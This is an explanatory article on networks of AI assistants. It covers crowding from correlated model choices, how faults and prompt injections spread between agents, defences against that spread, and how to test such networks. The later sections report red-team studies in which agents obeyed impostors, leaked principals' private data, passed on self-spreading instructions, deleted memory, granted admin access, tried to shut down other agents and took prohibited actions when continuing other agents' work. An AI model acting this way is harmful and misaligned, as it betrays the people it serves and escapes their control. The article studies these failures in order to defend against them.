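Suppose 3,000 groups in Ana's city want a room next Thursday at six. Their assistants use the same model and listings, and all have the same sensible instruction to book the best-rated room available. All 3,000 request the same room within a second. One gets it, and the other 2,999 all request the next-best-rated room. This happens without any lying, faulty assistants or messages between assistants.

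### Two roads and the 4/3 bound

Crowding can hurt users even when every assistant chooses well for its own user. Suppose drivers can reach a city by a ring road or a bridge. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them do. Since the bridge never takes longer than the ring road, an assistant looking for the faster route picks the bridge. All the others do the same, so every driver takes 60 minutes.

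If a share *x* of the drivers use the bridge, the average trip in minutes is:

60(1 − *x*) + 60*x*²

The average trip time is lowest at *x* = ½, when it is 45 minutes because half the drivers take 60 minutes and the other half take 30. Nobody is worse off than before, but the split doesn't last by itself, because any driver on the ring road could cut the trip to about 30 minutes by switching to the bridge.

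The economist Arthur Pigou gave a two-road example of this kind in 1920, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). Researchers call the ratio between the selfish average and the best one the price of anarchy, which here is 60 ÷ 45 = 4/3. In 2002 Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no road network can have a higher ratio, however complicated it is, provided that:

- the time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount that rises in proportion to its traffic
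- each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect it noticeably
- the drivers have settled into a pattern in which nobody could save time by switching alone

Real roads often don't meet the first condition, because traffic slows sharply when a road is nearly full. If the bridge's time rose with the fourth power of the share, everybody would still take 60 minutes, but the best split would average about 28 minutes. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) notes that the bound rises to 5/2 when individual travellers each make up a noticeable share of the traffic. Actual losses can be well below the worst case, and *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore.

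### Fifty copies of one model

The third condition is the least safe to assume for AI assistants, because copies of a model can keep making a choice that each would do better to abandon. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it. With an even split, every trip takes 60 minutes and no agent can gain by switching, so drivers should lose nothing by acting selfishly.

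Each agent saw its own recent trips and, in three of the four versions, a daily message that went to all of them:

| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all of them switched roads every day, so the crowd moved with them |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | They swung between the roads less widely |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | They stayed fairly close to an even split |
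| The tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on the same road |

After the warning, an agent on the crowded road could typically have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents often explained that they expected others to switch, and they were still avoiding the empty road after 100 rounds. Their average trip time was about 1.6 times the best possible average. This exceeds the 4/3 bound because that bound applies only when no driver has a reason to switch. If each agent had chosen its road by flipping a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

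A better model does not reliably prevent the problem. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road after the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it will.

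Twelve groups of 20 people who played the same game averaged 62 minutes, whether they were given the travel times or the tip and warning. Some people usually followed the message while others usually did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so people who leave such choices to an assistant may do worse than those who choose for themselves.

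### Thermostats and navigation apps

Shared default settings caused similar problems before anyone had an AI assistant. Lee and Zhang, engineers at Cornell University, studied smart thermostats in *Unintended Consequences of Smart Thermostats in the Transition to Electrified Heating* (2022). Many homes turn the heating down at night and back up before people wake. World Energy reports that if hundreds of homes keep a default start time of 6 a.m., demand peaks at 6:05, about an hour before daylight in a New York winter. The IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids* puts the increase in peak demand at nearly 50%.

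Zhang told Utility Dive that this was not yet a problem because relatively few homes had heat pumps, but would become one as more switched to electric heating. Later work by Saed Alizamir, described in UVA Darden's *smart thermostats and consumer behavior*, suggests that small changes to how thermostats are designed and used could both lower bills and ease the strain. One of the cheapest would be to ship thermostats with different start times.

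People can behave alike without intending to, as when households never change their thermostats' factory settings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) presents correlated behaviour as a new risk from AI agents on the mistaken grounds that among people it is always intentional.

Drivers who use the same navigation app share both software and data. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes apps that send drivers through residential areas and along secondary roads that can't handle heavy traffic. But Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* that crowding mostly shifted to main roads. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. When every driver followed the recommendations,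 traffic used 4% to 14% fewer road segments than when nobody did. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions from motorways and other large roads rose from 18% to 36%.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for typical traffic, so their simulation leaves out what residents complain about most, which is apps diverting drivers around a sudden jam. The same apps could crowd a main road on an ordinary morning and a village during a jam.

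The effect also depends on how many drivers follow the apps' recommendations. In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as more drivers followed them, but for most services the benefit stopped growing or reversed once more than 60% to 80% of drivers did. When every driver followed the recommendations, Google Maps' routes still cut emissions by about a fifth in Milan, while Bing Maps' routes raised them by 9% in Rome. TomTom's eco-routing, which is designed to save fuel on each trip, showed the same pattern.

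### How alike the models are

Assistants from different companies may not spread out without help, because even a weak correlation between their choices matters in a large population. Suppose a million assistants each choose between Tuesday and Thursday with equal probability. If they choose independently, the number that pick Thursday typically differs from 500,000 by about 500. If the correlation between any two choices is 0.01, the difference is typically about 50,000.

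In general, if each of *N* choices has variance σ² and the average correlation between two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

Adding assistants shrinks the first part but not the second. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to trading agents. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and examined the remainder of each model's trades after accounting for the gap between price and true value. Averaging over any number of such models could reduce the variance of this remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010. More capable models were more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike models were.

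Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while people's errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

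The evidence is more disputed for questions without a right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers. These scores come from software that turns the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that two answers to the same question can score highly even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 80%, although pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. This suggests that different models' answers are alike, but much less than the original scores imply. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) adds that a single score doesn't show how two answers are alike.

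A builder needs to know whether assistants make the same choice, which Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured directly. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour:

| Task | Copies of the same model agreed | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 58% | 14% |
| Match another player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from another player | 27% | 4% |

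The models were much better than people at making the same choice and much worse at making different ones. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of the same model, but more often than people. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, varied widely. When the task was to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time.

### Remedies and what they cost

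The simplest remedy is a random delay. A million appliances that draw 5 kW each need 5 GW if they all start together. If each runs for ten minutes and they start at random times over an hour, about a sixth are running at any moment, so demand is about 0.83 GW, while the total energy used is the same.

| Start times spread over | Peak demand | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 5 GW | None |
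| 20 minutes | 2.5 GW | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.83 GW | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 0.42 GW | 1 hour |

A half-hour delay makes almost no difference to a water heater at night, but it isn't acceptable for eight people who have agreed to meet at six. Ordinary software should also set the delay, rather than a language model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a pilot in which each agent could use a private random number to choose between two sides. Only 58% of the stronger model's choices matched the obvious rule of picking one side for numbers below a half and the other side otherwise, when 50% would have matched by chance.

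Prices that rise with load let people who are in a hurry go first. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would keep drivers evenly split between the bridge and the ring road, because the 30-minute bridge trip plus the toll would be equivalent to the 60-minute ring road trip. The average trip would fall to 45 minutes. But no driver would be better off until somebody returned the toll money, which would average 15 minutes' worth per driver. People with little money would also take the ring road more often.

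A price also has to rise as demand builds. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight, a million appliances will wait until midnight, and the 5 GW peak will return. Even accurate information can cause this kind of bunching. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the tip, the average trip time rose from 64 to 80 minutes.

An operator that can't charge money can discourage use of a crowded option by making it slower. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that raising travel times in the right way on two parallel roads cuts the worst-case total travel time from 4/3 to about 1.19 times the lowest possible, even counting the added delay.

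Reservations set a firm limit on how many assistants can choose the same time or place. An electricity company could divide each hour into six ten-minute slots and accept no more than 166,667 appliances in each. But somebody has to run the booking system, and assistants can hoard places. If 50 groups each hold two rooms while they decide, 100 rooms look taken, although only 50 will be used. Small deposits, or holds that expire within minutes, would discourage this. First-come, first-served booking also favours the fastest assistants. For the 3,000 groups, a fairer system would collect each group's ranked choices for an hour and then draw lots.

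Using different models can also help. Chong and colleagues tested a game in which 11 agents repeatedly chose one of two sides. Agents on the less crowded side won a point, and the rest lost one. A single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 0.11 points more per round than the other ten, which ran a weaker model. This advantage disappeared when two or three agents ran Gemini, and when six did, they earned 0.33 points less than the others.

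A simple model explains why. Suppose the weaker agents choose one side with probability ½ + ε and the stronger ones choose the other with probability *q*. The two groups cancel out when the stronger model's share is:

2ε ÷ (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

With the pilot's estimates, ε = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737, this share is 14%. Above it, the agents trying to avoid the crowd form a crowd themselves. The pilot had only one to three runs per setting, so the small advantage could be chance. The loss with six agents fits the theory better, though agents that share a rule could produce it without reasoning about the others.

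But different brands don't guarantee different choices. Cornacchia and colleagues found that routes from different navigation services overlapped by 76% on average, and mixing the services gave similar results to using only one. It may be easier to vary what the assistants are told. When Ezaki and colleagues warned five of 20 agents and gave the rest yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everybody. An operator that did this would have to explain to users why their neighbours got different advice.

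### When one operator does better

An operator that chose for every driver could alternate which half of them took the bridge each day, so that everyone averaged 45 minutes. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) of Google Research argue for something similar and ask whether traffic could be managed across a whole road network, as aviation manages airspace.

This is harder for an operator that serves only some of the drivers, because all the others take the bridge. An operator with a share *s* of the drivers does best for its customers by sending half of them round the ring road. Compared with everybody using the bridge, its customers then save an average of 15*s* minutes and the other drivers save 30*s*. With 60% of the drivers, that is 9 minutes for customers and 18 for everybody else. Both groups gain, but each customer would gain more by leaving or by ignoring the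 advice. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services recommend the best route for each driver, for the similar reason that the services can't make drivers comply.

One operator therefore does better than many independent choices when it controls most of the demand, knows the capacity and can share out the inconvenience over time. An electricity company whose customers let it control their water heaters meets these conditions fairly well. Independent choices are better when capacity is plentiful, or when people know things the operator doesn't, such as why Ben can't move his appointment.

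The greatest risk of central coordination is that one mistake affects everybody. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But when all the agents read the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the pricing error was five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with the random traders. An operator that assigns every trip also learns where everybody goes, and it can favour its business partners.

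Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether relying on one algorithm is as bad as its critics claim. They reject the quick comparison with planting a single crop, and doubt that a shared algorithm makes the same people more likely to be turned away everywhere. Their caution is useful for decisions such as hiring, where consistency has value. It is less reassuring for roads, which get congested when everyone picks the same one, or rooms, which run out, unless the algorithm assigns people to different ones.

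### Simulating a whole population

Testing assistants one at a time won't reveal these problems, because the best choice for one assistant changes as others adopt it. In *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, Chopra, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, points out that MCP and A2A let agents communicate but do nothing to prevent too many of them from making the same choice at once. He proposes protocols that detect when this is happening and offer agents alternatives. The protocols would also vary how agents find and rank their options. For example, a registry of rooms could list equally good rooms in a different random order for each assistant.

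To test such protocols, Chopra recommends Large Population Models, which simulate millions of interacting agents. *What can we learn from a billion agents?* explains that these simulations can trace how a small change in behaviour spreads through a population. They might show, for example, that having 5% of shoppers go at a different time prevents all congestion in a neighbourhood. This example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no test of the idea with real assistants. It also warns of surveillance and of people with access to the best protocols gaining at everyone else's expense.

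A simulation is useful only if its agents make the same mistakes as the real ones. Ezaki and colleagues compared their GPT agents with a standard model of drivers who learn from experience. Reporting yesterday's travel times reduced crowding among the GPT agents but greatly increased it among the drivers in the standard model. A planner who relied on the standard model would have withheld information that helped the GPT agents. But simulating a million agents over 60 rounds with the assistants' actual language model would take almost 60 million calls. Planners could instead measure how strongly the choices of a few hundred real assistants correlate and build that correlation into a larger simulation, which would take fewer calls.

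### Signs of crowding

An operator can notice many of these problems in its ordinary records:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Requests arrive within seconds of a round time, such as 6 a.m. | A default setting |
| Thousands of assistants want one room while similar rooms stay empty | The same ranking or listings |
| The crowd moves back and forth between two options | Everyone reacts to the same report |
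| One option stays crowded although the other is much faster | Everyone expects the others to switch |
| Demand jumps just after an update or an announcement | The update or announcement itself |

Ezaki and colleagues tell the third and fourth patterns apart by measuring how far the split is from even and what share of agents switch each round. They call a population frozen if a road's share is on average at least 25 percentage points from half, no more than 20% of agents switch, and the same road has the majority for at least ten rounds in a row. Other services would need different thresholds.

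Another useful measure is the ratio of the actual variation in demand to the variation expected if everyone chose independently. Independent choices would give a ratio of about 1. In the pilot by Chong and colleagues, the ratio was 1.6 when six agents used the stronger model and 2.6 when all 11 did. The operator should also compare average times for different kinds of users. In the groups of 15 agents and five people, the overall average was 71 minutes, but agents averaged 80 and people 44.

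These signs don't prove that the assistants caused the crowding, since thousands of people may want a taxi when a concert ends. The operator can check by giving a small random group of assistants a different default or message. If that group's requests spread out and its users are just as satisfied, the shared default or message caused the crowding. If the group keeps making the same requests, people probably want the same thing, and the operator needs more taxis or a fair way to share them.

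## Stopping faults and attacks from spreading

Crowding can occur even when every assistant works as intended, but a network can also fail because one assistant goes wrong and others follow it. Suppose Cara's assistant reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, obeys them, and passes them on in a message about the eight friends' meeting. Each friend's assistant also deals with a family, an office and perhaps a sports club, so a fault that began in Cara's assistant could reach thousands of strangers.

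### Why safe assistants can form an unsafe network

An assistant that goes wrong by itself once in 10,000 days is very reliable. Among a million such assistants, about 100 go wrong every day. How much this matters depends on how the other assistants respond to messages from those 100.

Networks of assistants may behave much worse than tests of single agents suggest. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of runs, depending on the model. When they took over work that was already heading towards the prohibited action, they took it in 40% to 95% of runs. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when someone asked for the same harm directly. An agent that rarely takes a harmful shortcut on its own may therefore still finish one that another agent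 started. However, the researchers put the unsafe work into the agent's own history, which probably influences it more than a message from a stranger's assistant would.

Such a failure can happen without an outside attacker. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood into a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack and roughly 1,200 used an unauthorised message board. It is still unclear how so many agents found the same board.

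Harm can also come from steps that each look innocent, as when the students' agents in the Washington study pooled their answers.

### Microsoft's network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) reports a test on a live internal platform. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer activated them every few minutes, so they could act without waiting for their users. They posted in a public forum, sent each other private messages, scheduled meetings, paid each other and traded goods. By the time of the test, they had been conversing for weeks.

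The platform already had some guardrails. Agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low reputation lost access to some tools. The platform also limited agents' use of tools and made them wait 30 minutes between posts. Rules like these can restrain one badly behaved agent, but the testers found four ways to make well-behaved agents cause harm.

In one attack, the testers sent a single agent a message that spread by itself to all six agents in the test group. Each agent disclosed private data from its principal's wallet, chose the next recipient and passed the instructions on. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. The message could spread without a software flaw, as long as the agents would follow another agent's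 request and had the tools to carry it out.

The testers also exploited a trusted agent's reputation by getting it to post a false accusation against another agent, then nudged a few more agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting details, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The voting system, which was meant to discourage bad behaviour, made the accusation more visible. Nothing in the thread identified the attacker, and the accusing agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post.

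Agents that tried to verify a false story were still fooled when they asked only accounts the attacker controlled. In this Sybil attack, three fake accounts told an agent the same story and vouched for one another. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds, then named five of its private contacts and summarised its conversations with them. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions.

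In the last pattern, the attacker asked an innocent agent to collect information about another agent's principal. The innocent agent rewrote the request in its own friendly words and obtained details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a pharmacy and an emergency contact. Ben's medical reason for being busy could leak in the same way through Cara's assistant, and Ben's assistant could not tell from the rewritten request who had originally asked.

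A few agents resisted by refusing to accept the three accounts' agreement as proof, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Others began to post warnings without being told to. One agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the statement spread through the same forum and votes as the false accusation, so a builder can't rely on good advice to have more influence than false claims.

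Microsoft Research describes individual cases rather than success rates, so the test can't show how much safer one model was than another. In a follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) note that the best models had been nearly immune to hidden commands in Microsoft's simulated market, yet GPT-5 struggled in the network. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics, many of them absurd. In 1,000 sales between copies of GPT-5.1 without these tactics, both sides always gained. With the tactics, the seller sometimes accepted a loss, so training against familiar tricks evidently doesn't protect a model against strange ones. Huang and colleagues add that forthcoming work found a similar weakness in GPT-5.4.

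### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave people more freedom to misbehave. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run programs and had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers wanted to learn which failures could happen, not how often they would.

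Many of the failures came from obeying the wrong person:

- An agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher.
- Another refused to reveal a social security number, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.
- A researcher took the owner's display name and opened a new private channel. The agent accepted the false identity, deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. It had detected the same trick in a channel where it could compare account numbers.
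- Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other's messages continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

Other cases show how one agent's mistake can affect many others. A researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution", a set of rules in a document that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher edited it, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also shared the document with another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email a false accusation to its entire mailing list.

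The agents also withstood some attacks. One refused to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, even when a researcher had encoded the instructions or put them in an image. One of the Claude agents warned the other that a researcher was making suspicious requests, and the two agreed to be more careful.

Their agreement was less valuable in another case. A researcher claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor supposedly controlled. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have given them the same reassurance. A second assistant adds little protection if it relies on the same source as the first.

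People started most of the agents' actions during the study, so it shows more about how an attacker can get in than about how far a fault would then spread.

### When a fault grows and when it dies out

In a simple model of how far a fault spreads, each affected assistant contacts *k* others and a share *p* of them comply, so it affects *kp* more on average. The fault dies out when *kp* is below 1 and can keep growing when it is above 1.

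With five contacts and 10% compliance, *kp* is 0.5, and one faulty assistant leads to an average total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 affected assistants, including itself. If compliance rises to 30%, *kp* is 1.5, and the average total after ten rounds is about 171, including 58 newly affected in the tenth. Even then, about a third of faults that start with one assistant will die out by chance, so an operator that has seen a few small incidents fade can't conclude that the network is safe.

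The message in Microsoft's test fits the model. Each agent passed it to one other and every agent complied, so *kp* was 1 and the message circulated without multiplying. If each agent had forwarded it to two others, the number of messages could have doubled at every step until no new agents were left.

Computer viruses follow a similar rule. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Kephart and White's finding that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. The cure rate matters because an assistant that stays faulty longer contacts more others. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a fault would spread if each agent had five contacts per cycle and operators cleaned 5% of affected agents per cycle. An affected agent would stay affected for 20 cycles on average and make 100 contacts, so the fault would persist if little more than 1% of contacts led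 to compliance. At the much higher compliance rates measured in the paper, at least 95% of agents would be affected at any time. The projection assumes an evenly connected network and a 5% cleaning rate, but it shows how widely a fault can spread when cleaning is slow.

In real networks, some assistants have more contact with others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 30 personal assistants that could not message each other. Their users exchanged ordinary files, and an assistant that read an infected file could store the attack in its memory and reproduce it in a later file. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those running three other models. Early in the outbreaks, each infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. But 53% of them infected no others, and the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the spread. Checking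 the most widely shared files first would therefore prevent more harm than checking the same number at random.

Compliance varies just as much. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to breed ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task adopted the ideas more easily than busy ones, which often forgot to pass them on. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, even when the researchers bred new ideas to overcome it. The same methods failed in a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, partly because agents distrusted posts more than direct messages. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

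The file experiment, published a month later, is more worrying because it succeeded with a newer model and in routine office work. However, an outside server helped its main attack by restoring the damaged text each time an assistant used it. The attack was also expensive to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 trial jobs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Better models seem to make attacks more expensive but not impossible, and an attacker who finds one that works can use it on every assistant with the same model.

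### What each defence costs

Every defence reduces contacts, lowers compliance or shortens the time in which a faulty assistant can act. Each also blocks some useful cooperation. The examples below start from five contacts and 30% compliance, so *kp* is 1.5.

| Defence | Example | Result | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer contacts | Three contacts instead of five | *kp* = 0.9 | Offers and help from strangers |
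| Limits on forwarding | Nothing travels more than three steps | About seven more assistants affected on average | Long chains of legitimate work |
| Separating instructions from information | Compliance falls to 10% | *kp* = 0.5 | Requests that no form provides for |
| Approval by the principal | People stop half of the harmful actions | *kp* = 0.75 | Time and attention |
| Quarantine | Isolation after half of the contacts | *kp* = 0.75 | Service, including for assistants under false suspicion |

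**Fewer contacts.** If all eight friends' assistants write to one another, each has seven contacts and *kp* is 2.1. If only Ana's assistant writes to all the others, they have one contact each and their *kp* is 0.3, while hers is still 2.1. A group with a leader should therefore screen the leader's messages most carefully. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that ideas spread poorly when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest of a team. But Ana's assistant has to deal with strangers to find a room. As a reasonable compromise, it could let unknown assistants answer a request with a price and a time, and accept open conversation only from people she knows.

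**Limits on forwarding and spending.** Network software has to count how many times a message is forwarded, because a model that rewrites the message may leave the count out. But if a go-between puts a request in its own words, the software can mistake it for a new message and restart the count at zero. Spending limits are harder to evade, and they ended the loop in Microsoft's test. By then, though, the loop had used up allowances that the principals might have needed for their own tasks. Ana can give each stranger's assistant at most 2% of her daily allowance, so that one assistant can't exhaust it. An attacker with fifty false identities still could, so this defence depends on identity checks.

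**Separating instructions from information.** A language model receives its principal's instructions and Ben's message as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues consider the model's inability to reliably tell them apart a structural feature rather than a bug that a developer can fix. Software around the model can help by dividing the work between two models. The first has no access to tools. It reads the incoming message and fills in fixed fields such as the day and the price. The second can use the calendar and make payments, but it receives only those fields. A field that accepts only a date can't carry a hidden command, though the date may be false. This arrangement is less flexible because, as with the caterer's contact form, an unusual question or offer may not fit any field.

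Memory needs similar protection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a program that checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. The program caught every infected memory but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones, so an assistant that used it might forget some of its user's real preferences. The file that an assistant loads every time it starts should have the strictest control. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents passed on a harmful idea in 55% of attempts when it was in that file, compared with 17% when it was in another. Requiring approval for changes to the file is a sensible precaution, though it makes the assistant slower to learn.

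**Approval by the principal.** People can stop a fault from growing without catching every harmful action. In the example, they need to stop just over a third to bring *kp* below 1. If they get so many requests that they approve 80% of the harmful ones, *kp* is still 1.2. An assistant should therefore ask about payments, private data and new standing instructions, but not about every message. It should also show where a request came from, since agents in Microsoft's test forwarded false security alerts to their own principals.

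Quarantining an assistant works best within minutes, before it has contacted many others. The operator must also find the files it has written. In one run of the file experiment, a single document went on infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so resetting the assistants' memories would not have ended the outbreak. Quarantine can also be abused. If votes could trigger it, the 42 agents in the false-accusation thread might have cut off an innocent one. An operator should act on signed messages and records of actions rather than votes, and have a person review each case soon afterwards.

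Several modest defences can work better than one severe restriction. If a compromised assistant has three contacts, 10% of contacts comply, and it is quarantined after reaching half of them, *kp* is 0.15. This calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, but one bad update could weaken the screening in every copy of an assistant at once. Using different models limits that damage. If an attack gets 50% compliance from one model and none from another, then with five contacts, *kp* is 2.5 when everyone uses the first model and 1.25 when half use each. Variety helps but isn't enough to stop the spread here. Builders often have less variety than that. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 trading systems, 12 of which ran on models from the GPT-4 family.

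### What remains unsolved

Nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in what it reads. OpenAI said in December 2025 that such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully "solved", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Builders should therefore assume that some assistants will obey these instructions, and limit what an assistant can do if it does. If Ben's assistant can't spend more than $40 or read his medical records, an attacker who controls it can't use it to do those things either.

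Tracing an attack across companies is also difficult. Microsoft Research recommends recording which agent told what to whom, because no single agent can see that a friendly question originally came from an attacker. One operator can keep those records on an internal platform, but in an open network each company would hold only some of them, and combining them would reveal who talks to whom. Companies could wait to share records until after an incident, but by then the fault may have been spreading for hours.

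Checking whether witnesses are independent is harder than checking their identities. Verifying who owned each account would have exposed the three fake accounts in Microsoft's test, but it would not reveal that three honest assistants had all read the same false web page. An assistant can ask each witness where its information came from, although A2A has a gap here that Eon had to fill with its own extension.

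Strict checks can also shut out the rightful owner. When the researcher who claimed to be the Claude agents' owner offered other forms of proof, both agents rejected them all. They were right to reject an impostor, but if somebody steals Ana's account, she will need her assistant to stop obeying instructions from it. She has to arrange a way to make it stop beforehand, such as a recovery key kept offline, because after the theft her assistant has no good way to tell her from the thief.

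## Testing a network and deciding who answers for it

A builder who has added deadlines, payment rules and defences against faults still has to test whether they work together. Good tests show how often the eight friends will end up with a usable room. They don't settle who repays Ana when her card has been charged $240 and nobody comes. That depends on the assistants' records and the law.

### Six measures

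The share of meetings that the assistants book is the obvious measure, but it leaves out much of what the friends care about. A fuller test has six:

| Measure | How to calculate it for the friends' meetings |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Share of runs in which everyone has the same booking and keeps earlier commitments |
| Gap to a planner with all the information | The friends' total gain as a share of what one program could achieve if it knew every calendar and preference |
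| Messages and cost | Total for all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes |
| Who gains | Gain or loss for each friend, the landlord and anyone else affected |
| Private data leaked | What someone could learn about a friend by combining all the messages |
| Time to recover | Time from a deliberate fault until everyone has a correct booking again |

Assistants can fall well short of the planner even when they complete most tasks. Suppose the best time and room would leave the friends $95 better off after rent. The assistants book 90 meetings out of 100 but often miss the best time, so the average booking is worth $80. The average gain over all 100 attempts is 0.9 × $80 = $72, or 76% of the best possible. Some test cases should have no suitable time, because otherwise an assistant that always books something would score well.

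An assistant that costs less per attempt can cost more overall if it fails more often. If an attempt costs 5 cents and succeeds 80% of the time, and each failure takes $5 worth of somebody's time to sort out, the average cost per attempt is $0.05 + 0.2 × $5 = $1.05. An assistant that costs 20 cents per attempt but succeeds 95% of the time averages $0.20 + 0.05 × $5 = $0.45.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people with stronger assistants, or more of them, could exploit everyone else. A tester can find out who gains because of their assistant by running the same negotiation twice, with the parties swapping assistants for the second run.

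Privacy tests should count disclosures as well as successful attacks. In the Washington study, Chugh and colleagues found that the professor's agent disclosed the professor's schedule even in runs where the students' agents failed to reconstruct it.

Small disclosures also add up. Under a method called differential privacy, any one calendar entry can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one answer, but for 20 answers it can reach e², or about 7.4. Hammond and colleagues note that the loss of privacy can grow quickly where nobody controls how many AI systems deal with the same person.

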